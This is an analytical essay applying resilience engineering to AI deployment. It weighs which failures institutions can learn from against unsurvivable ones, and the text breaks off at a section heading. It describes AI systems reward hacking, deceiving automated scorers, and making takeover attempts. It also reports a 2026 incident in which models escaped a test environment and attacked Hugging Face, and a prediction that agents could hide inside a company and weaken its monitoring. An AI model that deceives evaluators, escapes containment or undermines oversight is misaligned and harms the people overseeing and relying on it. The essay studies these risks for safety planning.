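# Designing AI deployment institutions that learn from failures instead of collapsing after them

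## Preventing failures and adapting to them: what resilience engineering says

Resilience engineering is a field of safety research about how organisations keep working through events nobody planned for. It took shape in the 2000s, and hospitals, airlines and manufacturers have since taken up its methods. Researchers in the field distinguish preventing failures from preparing to adapt to those that happen anyway, two jobs that safety work tends to treat as one. An organisation that prevents failures well may go years before anyone finds out that it is badly prepared to adapt, because only a failure tests that preparation.

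The institutions that put artificial intelligence into use are responsible for both preventing failures and adapting to them. These institutions include frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), the businesses that build products on those models, and the regulators that oversee them. A developer tests a model before release to prevent harm. When the tests miss something, it also needs a way to withdraw the model, find out what happened and change its practice. Most of the theory about how to divide effort between prevention and adaptation comes from older industries, and parts of it fit AI badly.

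### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a failure, recover from it and change because of it. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book at hiddencove.pages.dev, gives examples from medicine. A law that forbids a drug until its maker has proved it safe is anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly produce a medicine for a new disease is a form of resilience.

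Wildavsky thought that modern governments relied too much on anticipation and too little on resilience. He argued that forbidding any trial without a prior guarantee against error prevents errors, but also stops people from learning from them, including how to handle the next and larger one. The review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) identifies the premises of his argument. One is that nobody can be sure in advance which dangers are real. Another is that the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm, so banning them to prevent the harm usually loses some safety too. The most contentious is what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, which holds that the stability of a whole depends on its parts taking risks, and that a system that shields every part from failure loses its ability to adapt. He opposed state rescues of large firms on this ground.

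He still preferred anticipation when people can both predict what is coming and know what to do about it. If either condition fails, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a confident remedy for the wrong danger uses up money and attention and may do harm. *Risk and Safety*, an article by Wildavsky and Wildavsky for general readers, gives the requirements in more detail. Anticipation requires knowing the kind of harm, its probability and a remedy that will not make matters worse. Resilience requires much less foresight but much larger reserves of wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and organisational capacity, which people can use on problems they never expected.

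Engineers can easily predict that a customer-service chatbot might reveal one customer's address to another, and they know how to keep the addresses out of its reach. Both conditions hold, so anticipation is the right strategy. Nobody can list what a million users will do with a new general-purpose agent in its first month, so under the same theory it is better to watch closely and correct problems quickly.

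The theory has weak points even for the hazards it was written about. Wildavsky argued that because society gets safer while new hazards keep appearing, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short objects that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that public health monitoring, much of it done by activist governments, deserves part of the credit for longer lives. He also objects on grounds of fairness, because Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms, and the people who suffer from an error are often not the people who profit from the trial. That seems a serious problem for AI products, whose failures can harm people who never used them.

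Other readers have taken a more moderate lesson from the book. Katzman, in a review of *Searching for Safety*, held that good risk management needs both strategies, with anticipation for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic and resilience for unfamiliar ones. His scheme has no clear place for a technology that is both unfamiliar and possibly catastrophic. Wildavsky had touched on that case a decade earlier. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that a society in a precarious enough position must anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. This leaves open whether trial and error has any place where a failure would leave nobody able to investigate it and apply the lesson.

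### Safety-I and Safety-II

*From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care by Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders of resilience engineering, with Wears and Braithwaite (2015), distinguishes two meanings of "safety". Safety-I means that few things go wrong, while Safety-II means the ability to make things go right under varying conditions.

If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, a manager who thinks in terms of Safety-I studies the one failure, finds a cause and either removes it or adds a barrier against it. The manager doesn't examine the other 9,999 cases. Measuring safety by counting harms also makes safety budgets hard to justify, because a perfectly safe hospital has no harms to count, so its safety staff cannot show that their work achieved anything.

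Hollnagel and colleagues argue for studying successes because success and failure have the same source. Hospital staff are short of time, equipment or information, so they reorder tasks, borrow what they need, or skip a step that seems pointless that day. These adjustments nearly always work, and they are the reason the ward functions. Now and then, several ordinary adjustments combine badly. An investigator who looks for the broken part may find none, or may blame the last person to touch the patient. Hollnagel and colleagues want investigators to begin with how the task usually goes well, and to choose what they study more by how often it happens than by how bad the outcome was.

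This reflects a gap between work as imagined, which is the task as procedures and managers describe it, and work as done, which is what people do as conditions change. Some publicly funded health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and staff who tried to apply all of them all the time would bring the system to a halt.

AI companies have procedures too. Suppose a developer's rules require an engineer to review every alarm from the software that monitors its AI agents. At three in the morning, an engineer with 400 alarms waiting reads the first thirty and closes the rest in one batch, because alarms of that type have always been false. A regulator who inspects the written rule won't learn about this, and neither will the developer's own managers unless someone observes the night shift.

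Hollnagel named four abilities that an organisation can build to put this outlook into practice. Deutsch, Van and Mossburg (2022), in *Resilient Healthcare and the Safety-I and Safety-II Frameworks*, list them as responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. For an AI developer, responding means that someone is always on duty who can restrict or switch off a model. Monitoring means watching for signs of trouble in how people use the model and in what it does. Learning means changing the next release because of an incident. Anticipating means asking what the next model will make possible before customers find out. Together, the abilities cover the whole course of a failure, which fits the working definition in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011) that a resilient system can adjust before, during or after a disturbance and so carry on.

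Wildavsky uses "anticipation" to mean an alternative to resilience, whereas Hollnagel's fourth ability, to anticipate, is part of resilience. Woods's *Resilience and the Ability to Anticipate* describes this second sense as watching whether one's own capacity to adapt will be enough for the demands ahead. An organisation that misses signs that this capacity is shrinking is vulnerable to sudden collapse.

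### Four meanings of resilience

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, noticed that people who praise resilience often mean quite different things by it. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015), he sorted these meanings into four groups. An imaginary online shop that lets an AI agent handle refunds can show how they differ.

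Rebound is a return to normal after a disruption. For example, if an update makes the agent pay some refunds twice, the shop can restore last week's version and be running as before by the afternoon. It can do this without learning anything from the failure.

Robustness is the ability to withstand disruptions that the designers knew about. The shop caps every refund at a fixed sum and blocks the tricks that fraudsters are known to try on AI agents, so it is safe against those tricks. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, describes engineered systems as "robust yet fragile" because they resist known hazards but remain vulnerable to new ones, especially when designers have cut cost and weight until little safety margin is left.

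Graceful extensibility is Woods's term for a system's ability to stretch, rather than break suddenly, when events exceed its design. For example, thousands of customers might start sending their own AI agents to haggle with the shop's agent day and night, staying within the cap and using no trick on the list. The shop does well if it can move staff from other departments, let its agent draft refunds but not pay them, and keep serving honest customers while it works out a new policy. A shop that can only carry on or close does badly. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) treats this adaptive capacity as the meaning of "resilience" in resilience engineering, distinct from rebound and robustness.

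Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting through many such episodes over a system's whole life. Five years later, the shop has replaced the agent's underlying model several times and most of the original team has left. The shop is resilient in this last sense if it still has the people, money and records to rework its caps and monitoring again.

A company that promises a regulator "resilience" may mean only the first of these, a quick return to the previous version. That is worth having, but it is also the easiest of the four to demonstrate.

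### Can anyone run a complex system safely?

Two bodies of research disagree about whether good management can prevent serious accidents in high-risk systems. Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that such accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw and too fast for anyone to intervene. On this view, the system's structure makes an accident inevitable, and good management can only postpone it. In the same period, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that operate high-risk systems with very few errors, which they named high-reliability organisations. They held that the way people run a system can make up for its structure. In *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarises the practices that later researchers found in these organisations: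 staff dwell on possible failures, distrust simple explanations, keep a few people closely aware of the current state of operations, practise improvising, and let anyone halt the work.

The accident record does not easily settle the dispute, because a long run without disaster could mean either that good practice prevents accidents or that accidents are inevitable but rare. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is unpersuaded by the optimists. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) reports that organisations which devotedly followed high-reliability principles had some of the worst accidents of the past thirty years, including the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. She also distinguishes reliability from safety, since a gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but is more dangerous in the mall.

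Dietterich concludes from the high-reliability research that no one should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. This rule seems useful whoever is right. His example is face recognition. In 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales Police system identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff with time to check each alarm could perhaps manage that, but an officer with a body camera could not while facing someone who may be armed.

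High-reliability organisations also treat a shortage of bad news as a sign that they may not be vigilant enough. Much of the news they want is about near misses, which caused no incident but easily could have. Dietterich imagines a self-driving car that stays the required two metres from a pedestrian only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way, a near miss that would not count as a failure by the car's own measure.

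People do not volunteer such stories if they expect punishment. A just culture lets them report honest errors without being punished, but does not protect recklessness. People also stay silent out of habit. Through normalisation of deviance, they gradually come to accept abnormal signals because none has yet led to disaster. In an example from *Variability* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2019), someone postpones repainting a white storage tank, a little rust appears, and some years later everybody is used to the tank being brown.

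### Two objections

Ale and colleagues also make the sharpest criticism of resilience as a guide to policy. A society that can rebuild a collapsed motorway bridge is resilient against bridge collapses, but nobody would call a bridge safe enough if it had a significant chance of falling down. At a large enough scale, people can recover from almost anything, even though those who were on the bridge do not, so the ability to recover is no guide to how much failure to accept.

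Ale and colleagues argue that confidence in operators' ability to cope gives engineers and their employers a reason to skip the analysis of what might go wrong, along with the costly barriers it would recommend. This saves money immediately, but dangers that the analysis could have found turn up later as surprises. They call this a "culture of coping" and cite the 1977 Tenerife airport disaster, in which several routine ways of keeping an airline moving combined to cause a catastrophe: diverting aircraft to a small airfield, pairing pilots of very unequal experience, working with controllers whose English was limited, and taking off in poor visibility.

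An AI developer could fall into the same habit without anyone deciding to. If it can withdraw a model within an hour, another month of testing may seem hard to justify, even though the model may leak data in that hour that nobody can retrieve.

Hollnagel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They present Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary, tell managers to stay alert to the possibility of failure, and say that familiar methods are enough for most adverse events, so Safety-II does not dismiss prevention. Their answer is weaker on budgets, because they let circumstances decide the balance between the two approaches, and those circumstances include pressure on managers to cut costs. Ale and colleagues concede that rigid prevention also fails, since workers can stop a business without striking by following every rule to the letter. They favour a combination in which engineers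 collect data from both normal operation and failures, and use them to find dangerous combinations early. A British railway project does this for trains that pass signals at danger. AI developers are well placed to do the same because they can log nearly everything their systems do.

Leveson argues that Safety-I misdescribes safety engineering. In 2006 she edited *Resilience Engineering* with Hollnagel and Woods, whose *Prologue* to the book claims that hindsight has dominated efforts to improve safety. She has since rejected that view outright, writing in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments without waiting for an infection. Engineers start with the hazards, the states of a system that can lead to a loss, and try to design them out. If they cannot, they make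 the hazards rarer, and as a last resort they limit the damage. Where a nurse might connect a feeding tube to the wrong line, the best remedy is connectors that do not fit each other.

Leveson also objects that "going right" is too vague to serve as a goal, since a chemical plant can meet its production quota while poisoning the neighbourhood. She further argues that success is a poor source of lessons. In her account, most major accidents follow from the overconfidence that a good record brings, when people think the risk has fallen but it hasn't changed.

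Leveson seems to be right about the history, at least in aviation and similar industries. Hollnagel and colleagues can reply that their definition of Safety-I already includes acting on a risk that someone has identified before any accident, and that their subject was health care, where Leveson herself finds prevention less systematic than elsewhere. The two camps are closer on ordinary work than their tone suggests. Leveson wants continual oversight of operations to check that the designers' assumptions still hold, which amounts to comparing work as imagined with work as done. They still disagree about how much a run of good results can teach. Her caution carries weight for AI, because users keep finding new things to do with a model, and six months without an incident are therefore weak evidence that it will stay safe.

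Her own method runs into a different problem with AI. Traditional safety engineering starts by defining the conditions in which a system will operate and then works through the hazards in each. Dietterich points out that general-purpose AI has no such defined domain outside narrow applications, that the technology changes very often, and that the companies and regulators that should control it have poorly developed means of doing so. Hazard analysis is still worth doing, but it will be incomplete and will miss some failures.

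### What "collapse" can mean

Whether an institution learns from such a failure depends on what is left afterwards, and "collapse" can refer to different kinds of loss. A firm may close because customers leave and lawsuits use up its money. A regulator may stay open but lose its authority, because companies and legislators stop paying attention to it after a disaster in a product it had approved. Or the knowledge may be lost. The engineers who understood the failure take other jobs, someone deletes the logs, lawyers seal the findings, and a competitor makes the same mistake two years later.

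These losses can occur separately. Under Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, a firm's failure can even strengthen its industry, provided that its people and records end up somewhere useful. A company can also come through an incident with its revenue intact and look resilient to outsiders, even though no one who could explain what went wrong still works there.

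## Deciding which failures can be learned from and which must be prevented

When a firm closes after a failure, its competitors can still learn from its engineers and records, but nobody can learn from a failure that leaves no one with the means to study it. A developer therefore has to decide which failures it must prevent before it plans how to withdraw a model or investigate an incident, because those plans work only if somebody is alive and in charge afterwards.

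People can learn from a failure only if someone is left to investigate it and apply the lesson. This is true of most failures of AI products. If a chatbot invents a discount, for example, a customer complains, the company pays, and an engineer rewrites the chatbot's instructions. The difficult cases are unsurvivable failures, which would leave nobody able to do this. Researchers disagree about whether AI could cause one, and about how much people could learn beforehand from smaller failures.

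### Why some failures may allow no second attempt

Learning from a failure requires a survivor who can find out what went wrong and has the power to change it. Some AI failures may leave no such survivor, and trial and error cannot make AI safe against those. This is a reason to treat them separately from failures that people can learn from.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew an early version of this distinction in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but people can rebuild or cope. A terminal risk kills its targets or cripples them permanently. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom argued that people cannot manage such risks by waiting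 to see what happens and learning from it, so they must foresee them and pay for prevention in advance. He also warned against trusting habits and institutions shaped by disasters people survived, from car accidents to Chernobyl.

His scheme also shows that one party can survive a failure that another cannot. A medical chatbot's error may be terminal for a patient but endurable for the hospital, which can investigate the death. Learning from a failure requires that whoever would investigate and act survives it, whether a firm, a regulator or humanity as a whole. The hospital's ability to learn does not make the patient's death acceptable, and decisions about which failures to risk must account for such deaths separately.

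In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to AI alignment, the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. He argued that developers can learn a lot from weak systems, whose failures kill nobody. He called the first attempt at aligning a system capable enough to kill everyone the "first critical try", because a bad enough mistake in its goals would leave no one to correct it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later developed the point in a book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's thesis is that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

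Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted by readers in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divide the future into Before and After. Before, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After, it could do both, so it must never try. Developers have to align the AI Before, in a way that still holds After.

In their account, this is hard because the AI has different options in the two periods. They compare the problem to testing whether a co-worker, Bob, should be a national dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could have thrown him out at any moment, so the trial is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to read the AI's internal workings, or fool it into believing it could take over. Either way, they would be relying on an untested theory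 of how such a mind works and how it changes as it grows more capable. They would still need that theory even if progress from Before to After were slow.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) adds cases from engineering. Nobody could travel to Mars to repair NASA's Viking 1 lander, so its designers built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to manage its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander never received another instruction. A developer who counts on switching off or retraining a model also depends on a repair mechanism, which cannot fix a fault that disables it.

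NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but no test on the ground would have reproduced those eleven months exactly.

Joe Carlsmith explains in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) why the argument about first critical tries is weaker than it first looks. Sipping from a bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who is wrong about whether it is poisoned will not live to learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. The argument therefore needs reasons to think both that failure is reasonably likely and that developers cannot learn enough in safer settings that resemble the dangerous one. Engineers learned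 enough in such settings for the moon landing to work the first time.

Carlsmith also questions whether a critical try has to come at all. He ties it to the first moment when an AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried, and he thinks people should work to keep any single AI from ever reaching that position by keeping power spread out and defences strong. Groups of AIs are harder to deal with, because the best protection against one very capable AI may be several others, which might coordinate. He suggests denying them private channels of communication, though he doubts this would work on highly superintelligent systems. If he is right, people have some control over whether an AI failure could leave no survivors, because institutions choose how much any one system could do if it went wrong.

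### The case for learning along the way

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there is one critical try at aligning AI, but rejects the idea that earlier experiments and failures can teach nothing about alignment. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to study, and standards for understanding AI systems that they cannot yet meet. They can study even the nastiest case, an AI that behaves well in order to deceive them, before any AI is dangerous. Christiano also expects developers to keep training systems as capability rises gradually, so their methods would not have to work across one large jump.

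He concedes, however, that people usually solve technical problems because failure forces them to, and that developers can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Nothing would then compel them to solve it until it was too late. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less. This is close to the worst combination for institution designers, because developers could learn the necessary lessons but would not have to.

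OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases a release policy on a similar view. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. So it treated GPT-2, an early language model, with outsized caution and at first held it back. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this practice of releasing systems and learning from their use iterative deployment.

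OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a good example of failures that an institution can learn from. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. It could learn from them with little harm because few people had the model and the company could withdraw it.

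Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the 2025 statement because he thought the company was tilting towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That burden of proof suits failures the company can undo, but such evidence of an unsurvivable failure might arrive only with the failure itself. OpenAI had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. To keep that promise, it has to decide beforehand what would count as a shift and who has the authority to declare one.

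Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and propose resilience as the main aim of AI policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, so institutions will have time to adapt. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies, partly because that would create single points of failure.

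*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* treats resilience as a complement to restrictions on models, and gives three practical reasons for defences outside the model. AI is getting cheaper to build, so governments will struggle to keep track of everyone who builds it. Users can get round a model's safeguards or remove them. Many abilities also have both good and bad uses. For example, finding a flaw in software can help a thief exploit it or the owner fix it. The essay therefore recommends measures at each later stage of a harm. If AI makes fraudulent emails more convincing, police can enforce the law against fraud, email companies can improve their filters, and insurers can compensate the victims.

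The essay uses road safety as its precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, because of seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. This precedent fits fraud reasonably well, since institutions can learn a little from each of thousands of separate cases, but it fits an unsurvivable failure poorly, because nobody would be left to compensate or to collect statistics. Better defences would still make such a failure less likely. For example, a city with well-patched computers is harder to attack, whether or not AI progress is slow.

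The same reasoning can lead to riskier advice. AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) applies Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice to AI and concludes that open-source AI must be a cornerstone of safety. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. The rule works only if parts of a system can fail without causing the whole system to fail, and whether that holds depends on what the particular model can do.

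### Do lessons from small failures carry over?

Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from weaker systems. In the 2026 essay, he says that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the experience of earlier probes, and that NASA had still not learned enough. Sam Marks, replying under the essay, argues that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and that preparation with weaker AIs can reduce it substantially. Nobody on either side has measured the size of this reduction, which depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

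The optimistic case assumes that AI capabilities grow gradually. An alignment researcher in the discussion under the *Non-review* imagines a long sequence of deployed models, each slightly more capable than the last. If a tendency to act covertly were growing, it should show up as increasingly large failures. To avoid detection, the AI would have to hide its intentions perfectly for several generations while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher concedes that people might explain the failures away and so miss all of their many chances to respond.

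Others in that discussion answer that developers can only fix the failures they see. As they fix those, the remaining failures are increasingly ones their monitoring misses, and the monitoring gets its final test only when an AI can take over. One participant points out that training methods often look good under light use and then break when developers push them harder. A common example is reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing the task. Another participant wants developers to reach near-zero rates of lying, deleting users' code and similar faults in today's models before they build stronger ones. Someone who otherwise shared the worry warned that with a target of zero, every fall in the rate will seem like progress.

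Some lessons from small failures probably carry over to stronger models better than others. If a small incident shows that the engineer on duty lacked permission to cut off a model, that finding applies equally to a much stronger model. A patch against a known trick works only until new models have a better one. Findings about what an AI would do with real power carry over least, because any system would be expected to behave well under supervision when it gains nothing by misbehaving. Yudkowsky compares this kind of test to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

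OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports both camps. The company's existing tests, based on experience with earlier models, missed what the new model did, so those lessons did not carry over from one model to the next. But the company noticed in time and recovered. Developers could collect better evidence of this kind by recording, before running each new model, which earlier fixes they expect to hold, and then publishing how many did. A long series of correct predictions would strengthen the case for continuity, but would still provide little evidence about the step at which an AI first has something to gain by misbehaving.

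### Warning shots

A warning shot is a survivable failure that shows a much worse one is possible. If warning shots reliably come before the worse failure and people act on them, trial and error can work even when the worse failure would be unsurvivable.

Failed takeover attempts might give developers some warning. Developers retrain and replace models often, so an AI with hostile goals might expect to lose its chance and make a poor attempt at once. Carlsmith also thinks developers might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from it. But a patient AI that could foresee its own success would have no reason to reveal itself early, so it would give no warning. The AIs that try first will tend to be those that most overestimate their chances. Their attempts may look clumsy, even funny, so people may dismiss them.

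People may not pay attention to a warning. Christiano expects no consensus on the danger until systems already pose a serious risk each year, and humanity's handling of COVID further lowered his confidence in its response. *Warning shots*, an essay on public knowledge, raises the concern that a divided public would reinterpret a warning or overlook it amid other information before it had any effect.

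In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack tested these predictions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge the implications. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* said that little about the attack was new and asked why it had made an impression when earlier signs had not. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* expressed hope that the attack would prompt politicians to act, but observed that most of society was not reacting.

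Some politicians reacted to the incident. *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter of August 2026, reported that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and that Lieu cited the incident as a reason. In September, according to *AI #185*, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. The warning reached legislators within weeks, which is better than the gloomier predictions, but introducing a bill does not make any system safer. The September newsletter also reported that OpenAI had decided not to disclose an earlier event, known as the Wiki Incident, and outsiders cannot act on a warning they have not heard.

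Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an independent investigation of the attack, wrote in August 2026 that it might be the last warning shot. The agents had tried to deceive an automated scorer but made little effort to hide from human investigators. She thought they could easily have hidden from them if they had aimed to. Future groups of agents may hide their actions better, and companies may play down what they find. She expected that within six months the most capable agents would be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside the company that runs them. From there, she thought, they could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed over more and more of its work.

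Her argument about concealment does not depend on motive, because an agent that hides evidence to pass a test has still hidden it. Her facts also allow a milder conclusion. Perhaps the agents were only trying very hard to finish a task and found that deceiving the scorer helped, in which case better task design might fix much of the problem and later failures might stay visible. Developers and regulators would still be safer acting on a clear warning as if no clearer one will follow. That means agreeing in advance which events would halt a release, because after an incident everyone involved has a reason to call it minor.

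### What repeated trials cost

A simple model shows how quickly the risk of trial and error adds up. Suppose that people need to experience k failures before a technology is safe, and that each failure has the same probability c of being unsurvivable. They get through one failure with probability 1 − c, and if the failures are independent, they get through all of them with probability

(1 − c)^k.

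The chance of getting through five failures is 95% if c is 0.01, 59% if c is 0.1, and 3% if c is 0.5. To keep that chance at 95% or better, c must be no more than about 0.01.

Prevention and strong defences lower c. Good investigations lower k, because people who learn more from each failure need fewer of them, and a company that ignores a warning has to go through the same failure again. Sharing lessons between developers also reduces the total number of failures. If five developers tell each other nothing and each has to suffer five failures, the world has a 78% chance of getting through all 25 at c = 0.01. That chance rises to 95% if every developer learns from the same five.

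The disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky also fits the model. Christiano's view implies that most of the failures people need to learn from can happen in laboratories and with weak systems, where c is practically zero. Yudkowsky's view implies that the failure that would teach the essential lesson has a c close to one.

Among other simplifications, the model keeps c constant, although the danger of a failure probably grows with the capability of the system. If c rises over five failures from 0.001 to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the chance of getting through the first four is 85%, and the chance of getting through all five is 42%. A society can therefore have a good record when it is about to take its largest risk.

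The formula also assumes that someone knows c. Suppose that c is either 0.01 for every failure or 0.5 for every failure, and that both are equally plausible. Putting the average, 0.255, into the formula gives a 23% chance of survival. The correct figure is 49%, because people almost certainly survive if c is 0.01 and almost certainly do not if it is 0.5. It is therefore valuable to find out which c is correct before the failures begin.

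The formula also leaves out the people hurt by survivable failures and the benefits people lose by waiting. It assumes that failures are separate, countable events.

### Harm without an incident

Some harms may never produce an event to investigate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes one. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which is part of why these institutions stay responsive to people. If AI takes over more and more of these roles, the institutions can do without human cooperation and may slowly stop serving human interests. This can happen without any AI rebelling or even malfunctioning. In 2002, Bostrom described a related category, "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

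Suppose a city starts using AI to draft decisions on housing benefit. The drafts are good, and after three years officials approve most of them unread. After six, the city no longer trains new staff to assess claims. After ten, another AI handles the appeals, and no one there can decide a case without AI. Every step passes its review and most residents get faster answers, so an investigator would have no accident to reconstruct or date to start from.

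A slow change leaves more time to respond. Carlsmith argues that if separate AI agents seize power months apart without coordinating, a longer gap between them gives people a better chance of dealing with one before the next. Extra time helps less with gradual disempowerment, because people are also losing their ability to respond. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence the state.

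Democracies have reversed slow harms before, including child labour and leaded petrol. They did so while the people affected could still vote, strike and refuse to buy, so these precedents support optimism most strongly early on. Even then, waiting for incidents will not work. The city could instead measure each year how many cases its staff can decide correctly with the AI switched off, and stop handing over work to the AI when the number falls below a preset limit.

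### How to sort failures

Developers and regulators can sort possible failures by asking whether they can be reversed, how far they spread, how quickly they unfold and how easily they can be detected. The answers show whether learning by trial is acceptable and who should accept the risk.

Both the harm and its cause can be reversible or irreversible. A company can repay a wrong charge, but it cannot make a stranger forget someone's medical history. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the company can no longer withdraw it, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers.

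Spread is the number of people or systems a failure reaches before someone stops it. A fault in one model can appear in every product built on that model at about the same time.

How quickly a failure does damage matters relative to how quickly staff can respond. If a failure does all its damage in ten minutes and staff need forty to shut off the model, the off switch can't limit the damage. A developer should measure the response time in a drill, since people tend to overestimate how fast they would act.

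Detectability concerns whether anyone would notice a failure. Failures are hard to detect when damage builds up slowly, when victims do not know that AI was involved, or when the system can alter the records. A failure that could in principle be reversed belongs in a more serious class if nobody would notice it in time.

The table applies these questions to an imaginary AI agent that writes and installs software for a maker of home heating controls.

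| Possible failure | What sets it apart | Strategy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mislabels a button on the display | Visible and easy to undo | Try, watch and correct | The product team |
| It reveals when families are away from home | Nobody can take the information back | Prevent the known routes, give the agent less data, and learn from whatever still gets through | The company, within limits set by a regulator |
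| Its update shuts off two million boilers one night in January | It reaches everyone before staff can react | Install in 1% of homes first, test the way back, then widen in stages | Someone outside the product team approves each stage |
| Over ten years, every engineer who could run the system without the agent leaves | No incident marks the loss | Measure on a schedule and act at a limit fixed in advance | The board, or a regulator if the whole industry depends on such agents |
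| A far more capable successor escapes all human control | Possibly unsurvivable | Prevent it, and learn only from weaker systems, simulations and near misses | Governments, acting together where they can |

A company has less right to decide which failures are acceptable as more of the harm falls on people who never bought its product. It can weigh a mislabelled button against its own costs, but it can't accept a burglary on a customer's behalf. In the extreme case of existential risk, Bostrom notes that reducing the risk benefits everyone in the world, so markets will tend to provide too little risk reduction. A single government will have the same problem on a smaller scale. Agreement between governments is hard to reach, and Christiano lists holding back from powerful AI among the policies that need a kind of coordination that has often failed. Coordination is needed because a developer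 that stops alone does not remove the danger if its competitors carry on.

For the failure in the last row, people may lack the knowledge that Wildavsky thought anticipation requires, and they can't use trial and error either. The remaining option is to leave that capability unbuilt, or locked away, until research on weaker systems supplies the missing knowledge or better defences make the failure survivable. The developer should have to show that one of these has happened, because a regulator that waited for proof of danger might not get it until the failure occurred.

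Such a rule could stop almost anything, since people can imagine some way for most products to lead to the end of the world. Carlsmith's bottle of water is a useful check. Anyone who wants to put a failure in the last row should have to describe the steps by which it would become unsurvivable and give a rough probability, and others should be free to challenge both. When real doubt remains, the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. If officials treat a survivable failure as unsurvivable, people lose money, time and perhaps a useful medicine, but the officials can change their minds, which they could not do after treating an unsurvivable failure as survivable.

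The sorting also goes out of date. If the heating company lets its agent rent computers and hire contractors, or replaces the underlying model with a stronger one, failures that used to stay inside one building may spread beyond it. Somebody should review the list again before any such change takes effect.

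## Preparing to stop, roll back and absorb a failure

A developer that has sorted its possible failures still has to prepare for the ones it could survive, because it can't improvise most of what it will need. It needs a named person with the authority to stop a model, triggers written in advance, releases that reach users in stages, a tested way back to the previous version, spare staff and computing time, contacts for outsiders who may be hurt, and drills. All of these cost money even when nothing goes wrong, and a company can claim on paper to have most of them when it doesn't.

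### American and Japanese guidance

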